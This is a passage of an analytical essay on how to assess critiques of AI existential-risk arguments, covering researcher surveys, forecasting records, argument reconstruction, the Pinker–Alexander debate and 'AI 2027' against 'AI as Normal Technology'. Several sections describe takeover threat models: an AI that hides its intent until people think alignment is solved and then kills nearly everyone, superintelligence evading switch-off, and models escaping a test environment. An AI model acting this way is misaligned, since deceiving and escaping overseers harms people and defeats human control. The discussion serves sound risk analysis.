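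Field asked how well people knew various concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to the case for catastrophic risk, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (21% knew it fairly well or better, which the abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the concept were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", with a correlation of −0.23. The gap was larger on whether we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

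Field suggests scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but a correlation can't show it. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their concern may explain their familiarity. Something else, such as a taste for speculative arguments or having friends in the field, could cause both. The correlation is also weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

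In Field's data, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning and engineering concepts. A sceptic could reverse his suggestion and say that their fear comes from not knowing how the systems work, with about as much evidence as Field has.

The experimental part of the study avoids this problem because Field assigned the reading at random. Each participant read one of four short passages. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth, for comparison, was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to see the arguments, since a five-minute extract is a poor substitute for the full case and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

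### What researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, recruited through their papers at major conferences and in journals. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was about 5%, according to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Still, 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

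These numbers show that concern about extinction is common among people who build AI. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because the respondents' contributory expertise covers only the first of the six questions. Their answers about timing also show how unstable such estimates can be. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about being able to automate every occupation, which is almost the same achievement, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't consistently treat extinction as a real possibility, even if they will give a probability when surveyed.

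In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (March 2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London object that the framing of the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They say that asking for probabilities of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also mention that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. That focus is a reason to read the survey's questions carefully, but it doesn't show that any question is biased.

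For their own survey in the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. About 3% of the answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10% and misinformation with 9%. Another 4% named alignment and control, which they counted separately from existential risk, although many safety researchers would regard the two as the same worry.

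O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a "corrective" to the focus on long-term risks. It does correct the impression that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because the two surveys asked different things. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. No topic got more than 11% of the answers, so a low score doesn't show that researchers dismiss a risk. For example, only 7% named jobs, which doesn't mean the other 93% think jobs are safe.

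Both surveys also depend on who chose to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate and acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field. The answers predate the large advances of 2025 and 2026.

### Forecasting records

If few researchers are trained to forecast, forecasters may do better. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together specialists in AI and other dangers with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, which the institute later studied in an adversarial collaboration.

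Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved. One asked about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated progress, but the result favours the specialists' forecast by a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. This is useful but modest evidence because it comes from a single question.

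By 2026 the order had changed, at least on one measure. In June the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported when different groups expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Experts and superforecasters expected broader change much later. Assuming that AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at some point this century, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

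The same survey asked how long a task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. In November METR, which tests AI models, reported that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. That figure uses a lower success rate and a new set of tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the forecasts were right, but it suggests both groups may have guessed too low again.

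Forecasters have also answered political questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because the models were already out.

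A short-term record of this kind is directly relevant to the first premise of the catastrophic-risk argument, that developers will build systems more capable than people. Someone who has repeatedly expected AI to stall deserves less trust when they say that superintelligence is a century away. The record is much less relevant to whether developers can control such a system, and hardly relevant at all to whether losing control would lead to extinction. The specialists' better guess about a mathematics contest therefore doesn't show that their 3% estimate is right.

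Waiting won't settle the matter either. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. Ten years without a catastrophe should shift the odds between their views by only about 1%. Even if humanity survives to 2100, the odds will shift by only 9%, because the pessimist also thought survival was 90% likely.

Forecasts can be more useful if they concern near-term events that rival long-term views disagree about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that partly serves this purpose. The survey helps track the view that AI will soon automate its own research, causing a surge in capabilities and a range of dangers. If people who hold that view keep doing badly on such questions, their warnings of a sudden surge become less credible. Testing warnings that rest on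 a slower loss of control would require different questions.

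## Turning a critique into claims that can be checked

A security engineer or an economist can check a single claim, but most critiques of AI risk arguments are essays or posts that mix several claims with jokes and remarks about opponents. A reader can turn such a critique into checkable claims in six steps:

1. Remove the remarks about persons.
2. Write what is left as numbered premises and a conclusion.
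3. Repair the argument to its strongest form.
4. Sort the premises into definitions, facts, causal claims and values.
5. Find the premise that carries the conclusion.
6. Say what observation would change that premise.

The four kinds of premise come from an analysis of AI risk debates by Truong, Puranam and Koçak. Sorting premises this way is useful because people resolve each kind of disagreement differently. If two people mean different things by "superintelligence", they need to agree on a definition. If they disagree about whether an AI system caused a blackout, they need an investigation. If they disagree about how to weigh present harms against future ones, they may accept the same facts and still reach different conclusions.

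### A short example

*AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) responds to a breach in which an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people. Korman thinks the breach shows that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that AI companies' "fixation on a coming machine god" is making it worse.

"Machine god" is a jibe and can go, but the claim that the companies are preoccupied with superintelligence should stay. It's easy to remove too much at this step. "They predicted this in 2019 and were wrong" sounds personal, but it is a claim about a track record and belongs among the facts. After the first step, a reader might write the argument like this:

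1. An OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal.
2. Ordinary security failings made this possible.
3. AI companies pay a lot of attention to superintelligence.
4. If they paid less attention to it, their ordinary security would be better.
5. Breaches like this one are the main danger from AI.

The conclusion is that the companies' preoccupation makes the main danger worse. A common mistake in writing premises is to pack several claims into one, so that a fault in any of them seems to refute the rest. Another is to add a missing premise without noticing. Korman's complaint needs something like premise 4, but a reader supplied the wording used here.

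The third step is to repair the argument. Korman doesn't need the companies' security to be *much* better without the preoccupation, since a small improvement would still support a weaker version of the conclusion. Readers who skip this step end up refuting a careless sentence. Repairing too much is worse, because it produces an argument the critic doesn't hold. Readers may then give the critic credit for it, or refute it and believe they have answered the critic. They can guard against this by putting a quotation from the critic beside each premise and marking any premise without one as their own or, better, by sending the critic the list of premises.

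Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims and premise 4 is a causal claim. Premise 5 is partly a value judgment worded as a fact, because which danger is "main" depends on how someone weighs frequent small harms against an unlikely enormous one. Critics and advocates both hide value judgments in words such as "real", "serious" and "speculative".

A reader can find the premise that the conclusion depends on by supposing each one is false in turn. If there had been no Medicare breach, Korman could have cited the attack on Hugging Face instead. But if premise 4 is false, the companies' interest in superintelligence does not harm their security, and the complaint fails. Readers often dispute the premise that is easiest to attack, even if the argument doesn't depend on it.

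Finally, researchers could test premise 4 by comparing the security records of companies that talk a lot about extinction with those of similar companies that don't. The usual mistake is to choose an observation so vague that each side can interpret it as it likes. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggested that people worried about AI should seriously reconsider if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today", but admitted to not knowing how to define this precisely and asked readers for help. Setting a date in advance was a good idea, but without a measure, people in 2028 will probably disagree about whether anything has changed.

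### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics make a broader version of Korman's complaint. Marcus, for example, thinks that constant attention to end-of-the-world scenarios has made AI's current harms worse. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected several versions, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by David Thorstad and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. From these they reconstructed a single "Distraction Argument", which runs roughly as follows:

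1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - a. It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - b. It lets technology executives dominate the public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
   - c. It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - d. It leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

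Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and also made people more worried. AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but executives in other industries already were, and they usually played risks down. As for politicians, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one that focused on catastrophic risk.

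Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the conclusion suits his employer. But most of the evidence they cite is public, so readers can check it.

Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. Newsom's veto shows that one governor didn't prioritize catastrophic risk, but not how many hours legislators and their staff had already spent on the bill or how they would otherwise have used that time. The new deepfake laws have the same limitation, because legislators might have passed more of them if nobody had been discussing extinction.

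The reconstruction is also flawed because Premise 1 lists four effects together, so it is false if even one is missing. A critic needs only one of them to make the complaint. The word "distracts" is vague, since nobody says how much distraction would count. Swoboda and colleagues concede there could be *some* distraction. They mention that cleaning bias out of training data may be a priority for someone worried about present harms and useless to someone worried about extinction. They reject only the claim that the distraction is large.

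They say they care less about what any particular critic meant than about the line of thought. That is a reasonable choice for philosophers, but it means a flaw in their version of the argument isn't necessarily a flaw in Gebru's.

The conclusion depends on the premise that attention is scarce, so more attention to extinction means less for everything else. Alexander describes a version in which every inch of newspaper space given to human extinction can't go to plagiarism or water use. Stated this way, the premise is a causal claim, and part of it is easy to test by experiment.

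Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran that test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They carried out three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting data. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

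Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones whichever headlines they saw. This makes the result more convincing, because concern about immediate harms had plenty of room to fall.

The experiment is good evidence against one mechanism, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination or misinformation. But the researchers chose which headlines participants saw. A newspaper editor with limited space has to pick one story over another, so a reader who would care about both may see only one. People answering a survey can also say they are very concerned about everything, because they don't have to give anything up.

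The experiment doesn't test whether talk of extinction takes limited money and lawmakers' time away from present harms, which is what many scholars of those harms complain about. Researchers could check foundations' grant records to see whether donors who began funding work on extinction cut their grants for work on present harms. If most of the new money came from donors who had never funded AI ethics, the ethics scholars lost little funding. Researchers could also count the hearing hours that several legislatures spent on each topic before and after 2023. For now, talk of extinction doesn't seem to distract the public, but its effect on institutions is unknown.

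### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander spent the autumn of 2026 arguing over AI risk, and much of what they wrote was about each other. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. He also accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

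Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing that formal debates with an audience vote reward put-downs and do little to find the truth. He apologised for any unintended offence and denied ever calling Alexander names, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that Pinker's public writing on the subject was "dishonorable", and that it would be satisfying to watch him squirm on stage.

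Almost all of this can be set aside. Whether Pinker spread those remarks is a matter of record and may affect his reputation for fairness, but it has no bearing on what AI will do. Pinker is right that calling a scenario preposterous differs from insulting the people who believe it, but the word gives no reason to reject the scenario. His main example is an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips, and someone who finds that absurd may still find other routes to disaster plausible.

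In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published an exchange with Steven Pinker about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. In the comments collected in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, one reader is saddened that Pinker shows no familiarity with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Another asks, "Can you quote something specific where he makes a mistake?" The second reader's question is a much better way to start, because it asks for a specific claim that others can check.

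Pinker's central argument concerns the nature of intelligence. He says that people who predict doom treat it as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans to smart humans and then on to an all-knowing machine. As numbered premises, the argument is roughly:

1. Forecasts of superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that people can extrapolate.
2. In fact, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others.
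3. Any such system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, which limits what it knows.
4. A system with these limits could not overpower humanity.

Premise 4 is an addition that repairs the argument. Without it, the other premises imply nothing about catastrophe, because a machine could have gaps in its abilities and still be very dangerous.

Alexander says he doesn't need premise 1. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass human beings. He also says that Pinker has expected progress to stall at each stage since about 2019. In 2022 they discussed GPT-3's failure to count the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander thought later models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't.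 In 2023 Pinker said he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

Pinker's past predictions are fair evidence because they are specific and have turned out wrong. GPT-4 could count the trophies. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. On exponential improvement, METR reported in November that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Pinker's forecasts of what the next models won't be able to do therefore deserve little weight, as does any critique that depends on them.

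Alexander's argument also has a gap. A score can rise with every generation without ever passing a particular level, as the series 50, 75, 87.5 and so on never reaches 100. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but replies that nobody has a good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability. That seems right, and models already outperform nearly everyone in parts of mathematics. This makes superhuman ability likely in many fields, but it doesn't show that all the abilities needed to overpower humanity will arrive together.

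Alexander tries to fill the gap with evidence that different mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and he cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He finds the same pattern across generations of AI, where the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

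The comparison across generations is weaker than it looks. Newer cars are faster, safer and quieter than cars from 1960, but that doesn't mean these traits come from one underlying quantity, because engineers worked on all three. AI developers have likewise improved training data, computing power and methods at the same time. Alexander says the extra skills often appear without specific training. That is better evidence, because a skill nobody worked on has to come from something the models learned for other purposes.

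This evidence does little to answer premise 3. A mathematician can prove a theorem without observing anything new about the world, so the models' success in mathematics is only weak evidence of how far a machine can get without experiments. The need for experiments also limits some fields more than others. An AI agent trying to break into a computer can test thousands of approaches in an hour and see at once which ones work, but an agent studying how a virus spreads between people needs laboratories or outbreaks, and both take time. Premise 3 is therefore a better reason to doubt a sudden biological catastrophe than a sudden wave of hacking.

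#### A stronger argument that isn't Pinker's

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, offers a more rigorous version of Pinker's first point. He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if one amount of it is made up of smaller amounts, as two metres is made up of two single metres. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. An IQ score shows how far someone is from the average of a reference group, and a person who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

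Brock's argument seriously weakens some forecasts. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and this formula means little if intelligence has no units. But Brock's point barely affects Alexander's argument, which depends only on a ranking, just as we can know that diamond will scratch topaz without knowing how much harder it is.

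Repairing Pinker's argument by substituting Brock's would therefore be unfair to Pinker. The new version would omit Pinker's claims about uneven abilities and the need for experiments, and Alexander could defeat it with the point about rankings. Uneven abilities are the more serious problem for Alexander, because a machine that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others has no single place in the ranking.

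#### Pinker's rejoinder

Pinker (2026) replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He starts with the doomsday scenario that Alexander helped write for "AI 2027", a forecast published in April 2025, and notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI causing human extinction at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary in Rand's voice, reports that Pinker again calls intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points".

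According to Robbins, Pinker also argues that AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people make protects us against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of them. This argument is separate from the one about intelligence and probably better, because even a very capable machine can't do anything without a power supply. The two sides can stop arguing about whether intelligence is a quantity and ask whether people will give AI systems control of the things those systems depend on.

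Robbins notes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and says the public has little idea what they disagree about. The table separates the questions that later evidence has answered from those that are still open.

| Pinker's claim | Kind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models will go on failing at simple reasoning | Fact | Wrong for the examples he and Alexander discussed |
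| AI is unlikely to improve exponentially | Fact | Wrong on METR's measure, which covers mostly software tasks |
| Forecasts of superintelligence treat intelligence as one quantity | Fact about opponents | True of some forecasts, but Alexander's doesn't need it |
| Intelligent systems are good at some problems and not others | Partly a definition | Open, since what matters is which problems |
| Knowledge of the world requires observation and experiment | Fact | Success in mathematics doesn't test it |
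| AI relies on chips and power that people supply | Fact | True now, and the dispute is about how long it will last |

### "AI as Normal Technology" against "AI 2027"

Two of the most influential accounts of AI's future also disagree mainly about whether people will hand over control. In the race ending of "AI 2027", AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. One of them waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, covers large areas with factories and solar panels, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. When the forecasters published, they named 2027 as the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

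Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The description and prediction are about facts and causes, but the prescription also depends on values, so evidence for the first two isn't enough to establish it.

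Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later reduced their thesis to its core. With one premise added from the original essay, the argument is:

1. AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when developers build it.
2. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them all take time, so the largest effects will take decades.
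3. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

They conclude that people have many chances to shape what AI does and can remain in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

This list does not include the premise that AI will stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a later model solving a famous problem would not be a reason to abandon the view. So test scores are the wrong evidence for choosing between the two accounts, although people on both sides use them this way.

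#### Speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that forecasters who understand the technology can still get its effects on society wrong. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on "AI 2027", wrote a forecast of the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor found its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but its social ones mostly wrong in direction, and report that Kokotajlo conceded this. That's a good reason to be unsure about the social predictions in "AI 2027". But it's better evidence that social effects are hard to predict than that they will be slow, so it's also a reason to be unsure about their essay's own forecast of gradual change over decades.

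The premise about adoption also matters less to "AI 2027" than it first appears. In the scenario, the first user of a new model is the AI company itself, which can put it to work on its own research the day it is ready. Hospitals and courts may take decades to trust AI with important decisions, but that would not stop the company from doing this. Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, as the scenario predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, so for them the important question is what happens when the improved system is used in the outside world.

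"AI 2027" needs very fast adoption at the stage where its superintelligence builds enough factories and solar panels within a few years to do without people. The scenario depends on governments and companies willingly supplying the land, machinery and permits for the first of them, so slow adoption would be a serious obstacle.

#### Control

The attack on Hugging Face is already a problem for premise 1, because the harm came during development, when the OpenAI models involved had not been released to the public. A defender could reply that running a model inside a company counts as deployment. But then deployment begins almost as soon as the model exists, and people have much less time to put protections in place than they were supposed to.

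The attack is weaker evidence against premise 3. The models got past one external limit, the test environment, but they didn't get control of their own power supply or chips. How reassuring this is depends on how far the next system could get, and we can't tell that from a single incident.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that people would pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could threaten humanity. They could refuse to build it, deny it weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the later checkpoints would hold because a superintelligence, by definition, outperforms people in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning, and so would find ways around them. This reply works only if such a machine is possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. The reply rests mostly on a definition,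 so evidence about particular abilities would be more useful. For example, researchers could measure how often an AI system persuades trained staff to give it access they have orders to refuse.

#### Indicators that would separate them

A long calm would not tell the two accounts apart. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, and in "AI 2027" people *believe* they are in control until shortly before they die. A useful indicator has to differ earlier than that. Some candidates follow from the premises:

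| Indicator | If AI is a normal technology | If "AI 2027" is roughly right |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a model passing tests for a high-stakes job and employers letting it work unsupervised | Years or decades | Months |
| Effect of faster AI research on the rest of the economy | Small at first, because products and adoption lag behind | Large within a year or two |
| People's part in important decisions | More jobs consist of controlling AI | People approve what AI proposes without being able to check it |
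| New factories and power plants | People plan, build and run them | AI systems plan and run them, and robots build more |

The first and last rows are the most useful because outsiders can measure them. The third is the hardest to measure, since an official who approves every recommendation may be exercising judgment or may have stopped doing so. An auditor could insert some bad recommendations and count how many the official approves.

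The indicators also need thresholds and dates. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to put probabilities on their predictions, and they say parts of their framework may eventually need revising, at a point too far off for anyone to usefully anticipate. They also describe their core thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. Nearly everyone can agree that a long chain of causes connects a new model to its effects on society. But their conclusion that governments can do without drastic measures also depends on that chain being slow and on people keeping control of it, which are stronger claims.

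Members of the two camps have since written together about where they agree. Their remaining disagreements could become clearer soon, because in the scenario AI takes over AI research next year.

### Critiques that don't depend on what AI can do

A critique that rests on something AI can't do soon goes out of date, so it helps to check when it was written before relying on it. Other critiques would be just as strong even if capabilities grew much faster than anyone expects.

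One critique concerns numerical estimates of the risk. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% because stating a probability implies expertise. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the same habit of inventing a number when a question is too complicated to follow. Building a more powerful model wouldn't resolve this objection, because we would learn more about what AI can do but still have no record of predicting extinctions.

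The objection is sound, but it applies to low estimates as much as high ones, since someone who says the chance is 0.1% has no better record than Hubinger. It is a reason to ask what the estimate is based on, but not to think the risk is small.

Richard Hanania has written about a different possibility, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* contains the email discussion with Pinker that followed. If each gain in intelligence adds less power than the last, a machine could be far smarter than people without being far more powerful. Rapid progress on tests wouldn't refute this. Researchers could check this in narrow areas by measuring whether models with much higher scores also make much more money or break into many more networks.

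Swoboda and colleagues discuss a third critique, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, greed or poor regulation. There are already good reasons to reduce these failings, so the critique concludes that society needn't spend much on studying AI takeover. Building more capable AI wouldn't refute this, because people would still have chosen to build the system and connect it to things.

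The claim that an AI disaster would require a human failing is weak if "failing" is defined too broadly. Suppose many careful researchers each publish something harmless, and the results turn out to be dangerous in combination. A defender of the claim can call the lack of coordination a human failing, but if every possible disaster counts as one, the claim is true by definition and gives no guidance. It becomes useful when the critic names a particular failing, such as companies testing dangerous models on computers that can reach the internet. Swoboda and colleagues point out that working out which failings matter most may require studying how a takeover could happen.

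Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about policy also depends little on AI capabilities. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is quite likely can accept this and still want the measures, because the harm they would do if AI is normal has to be weighed against the harm they might prevent if it isn't. To decide whether to adopt them, a legislator has to estimate how likely each case is and decide how much freedom and economic growth a country should give up as insurance.

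## Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

Manufactured doubt is disagreement that someone produces or amplifies to delay action rather than to find out what is true. It is the best reason to pay attention to motive, because people who only want delay can succeed without winning an argument. Breaking a critique into claims and checking them takes time, which is wasted if the critic will repeat the same objection whatever the answer.

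### How doubt buys time

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes the classic case of manufactured doubt. By late 1953 studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the heads of the big American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm. On its advice they set up a research committee, which paid respectable scientists to look into other possible causes of cancer. The companies could then tell journalists that the question was still open, without having to show that smoking was safe. One industry executive wrote, "Doubt is our product" (quoted in Weinel, *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, 2008). The dispute lasted from the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s, according to Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, and the companies kept selling cigarettes throughout.

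Such a campaign also takes more work to answer than to run. If an objection takes an hour to write and ten hours to answer properly, one paid critic can keep ten researchers busy. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, describe what happened to Michael Mann, whose graph of past temperatures showed a sharp recent rise. Two critics from outside climate science attacked the graph, and climate scientists soon found serious faults in their work. In 2005 the congressman Joe Barton nevertheless cited the controversy in a letter demanding Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Barton had no power to compel an answer, but Mann felt he had to give one and needed lawyers to do it.

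Bad-faith dissent may lead other researchers to avoid a subject. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, lists this among its harms, along with making settled questions look open. Some climate scientists told Oreskes and Conway that they had avoided making strong claims for fear of attack.

### Bad faith as a test

In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes proposed a way to recognise illegitimate dissent. As Miller summarises it, the dissenters must be acting in bad faith, and they or their sponsors must stand to lose money if people accept the consensus. A consultant who doesn't believe his own reports on smoking would meet both conditions, but an industry chemist who believes her results and discloses who paid for them would not meet the first.

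The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think tests of this kind fail. Furman, reviewing their book *The Fight against Doubt*, reports their point that financial interests are common on the mainstream side too. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri had a stake in alternative energy while he chaired the United Nations climate panel. A rule against financial interests would exclude both.

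Bad faith is harder to detect than a shareholding. Scientists work for many reasons at once, including curiosity, ambition and dislike of a rival, and an outsider can rarely tell which matters most. We know a good deal about what tobacco companies privately believed, but mainly because lawsuits and leaks exposed their internal papers in the 1990s, after most of the delay had happened. An insincere objection can also be correct, since a hired critic may find a real error in a dataset.

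Honest critics can also be mistaken for paid ones. Michael Siegel, a tobacco-control researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he began to criticise anti-smoking groups for exaggerating how quickly second-hand smoke harms the heart. He writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that fellow campaigners called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from an email discussion list. Decades of fighting paid opponents may have made them quick to suspect him of being one. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* argues that manufactured criticism can encourage bad intellectual habits in people who have to work around it, which would fit this case.

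Philosophers have proposed two other tests that avoid questions of sincerity. The first is whether dissenters respond to criticism, and the second is whether they share the field's standards for judging theories. De Melo-Martín and Intemann reject both. They ask who gets to decide that a dissenter has failed to respond, and when a community may stop listening. A company with a large staff can send a polite reply to every criticism and change nothing, while an honest scientist working alone may give up answering. The two sides may also share a standard but disagree about whether someone has violated it, as when one group sees a signal in data that the other considers noise. Or they may agree that a good theory should be both simple and accurate but disagree about which matters more.

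De Melo-Martín and Intemann argued in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) that targeting dissent as an obstacle to policy is "both misguided and dangerous". In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they go further and say the usual remedies could make things worse. They would rather build public trust, since people who trust mainstream scientists can tolerate a lot of bad dissent without harm.

Nash's *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science* (2018) replies that leaving dissent alone can also be misguided and dangerous, that relying heavily on education has its own risks, and that targeting is sometimes the best option overall. Nash seems right about the tobacco case, where trust would have grown too slowly to help people who were already smoking. But "targeting" covers both publishing the name of a study's sponsor, which gives readers more information, and expelling someone from a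 discussion, which gives them less. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's warnings apply much more to expulsion.

### Who pays for a mistake

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner try to identify harmful dissent without relying on anyone's motives. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the UN climate panel's 2007 report. Biddle and Leuschner find nothing necessarily wrong with this offer, because scientists often set out to get a particular result, and the desire for money or fame can lead them to try approaches that others have neglected.

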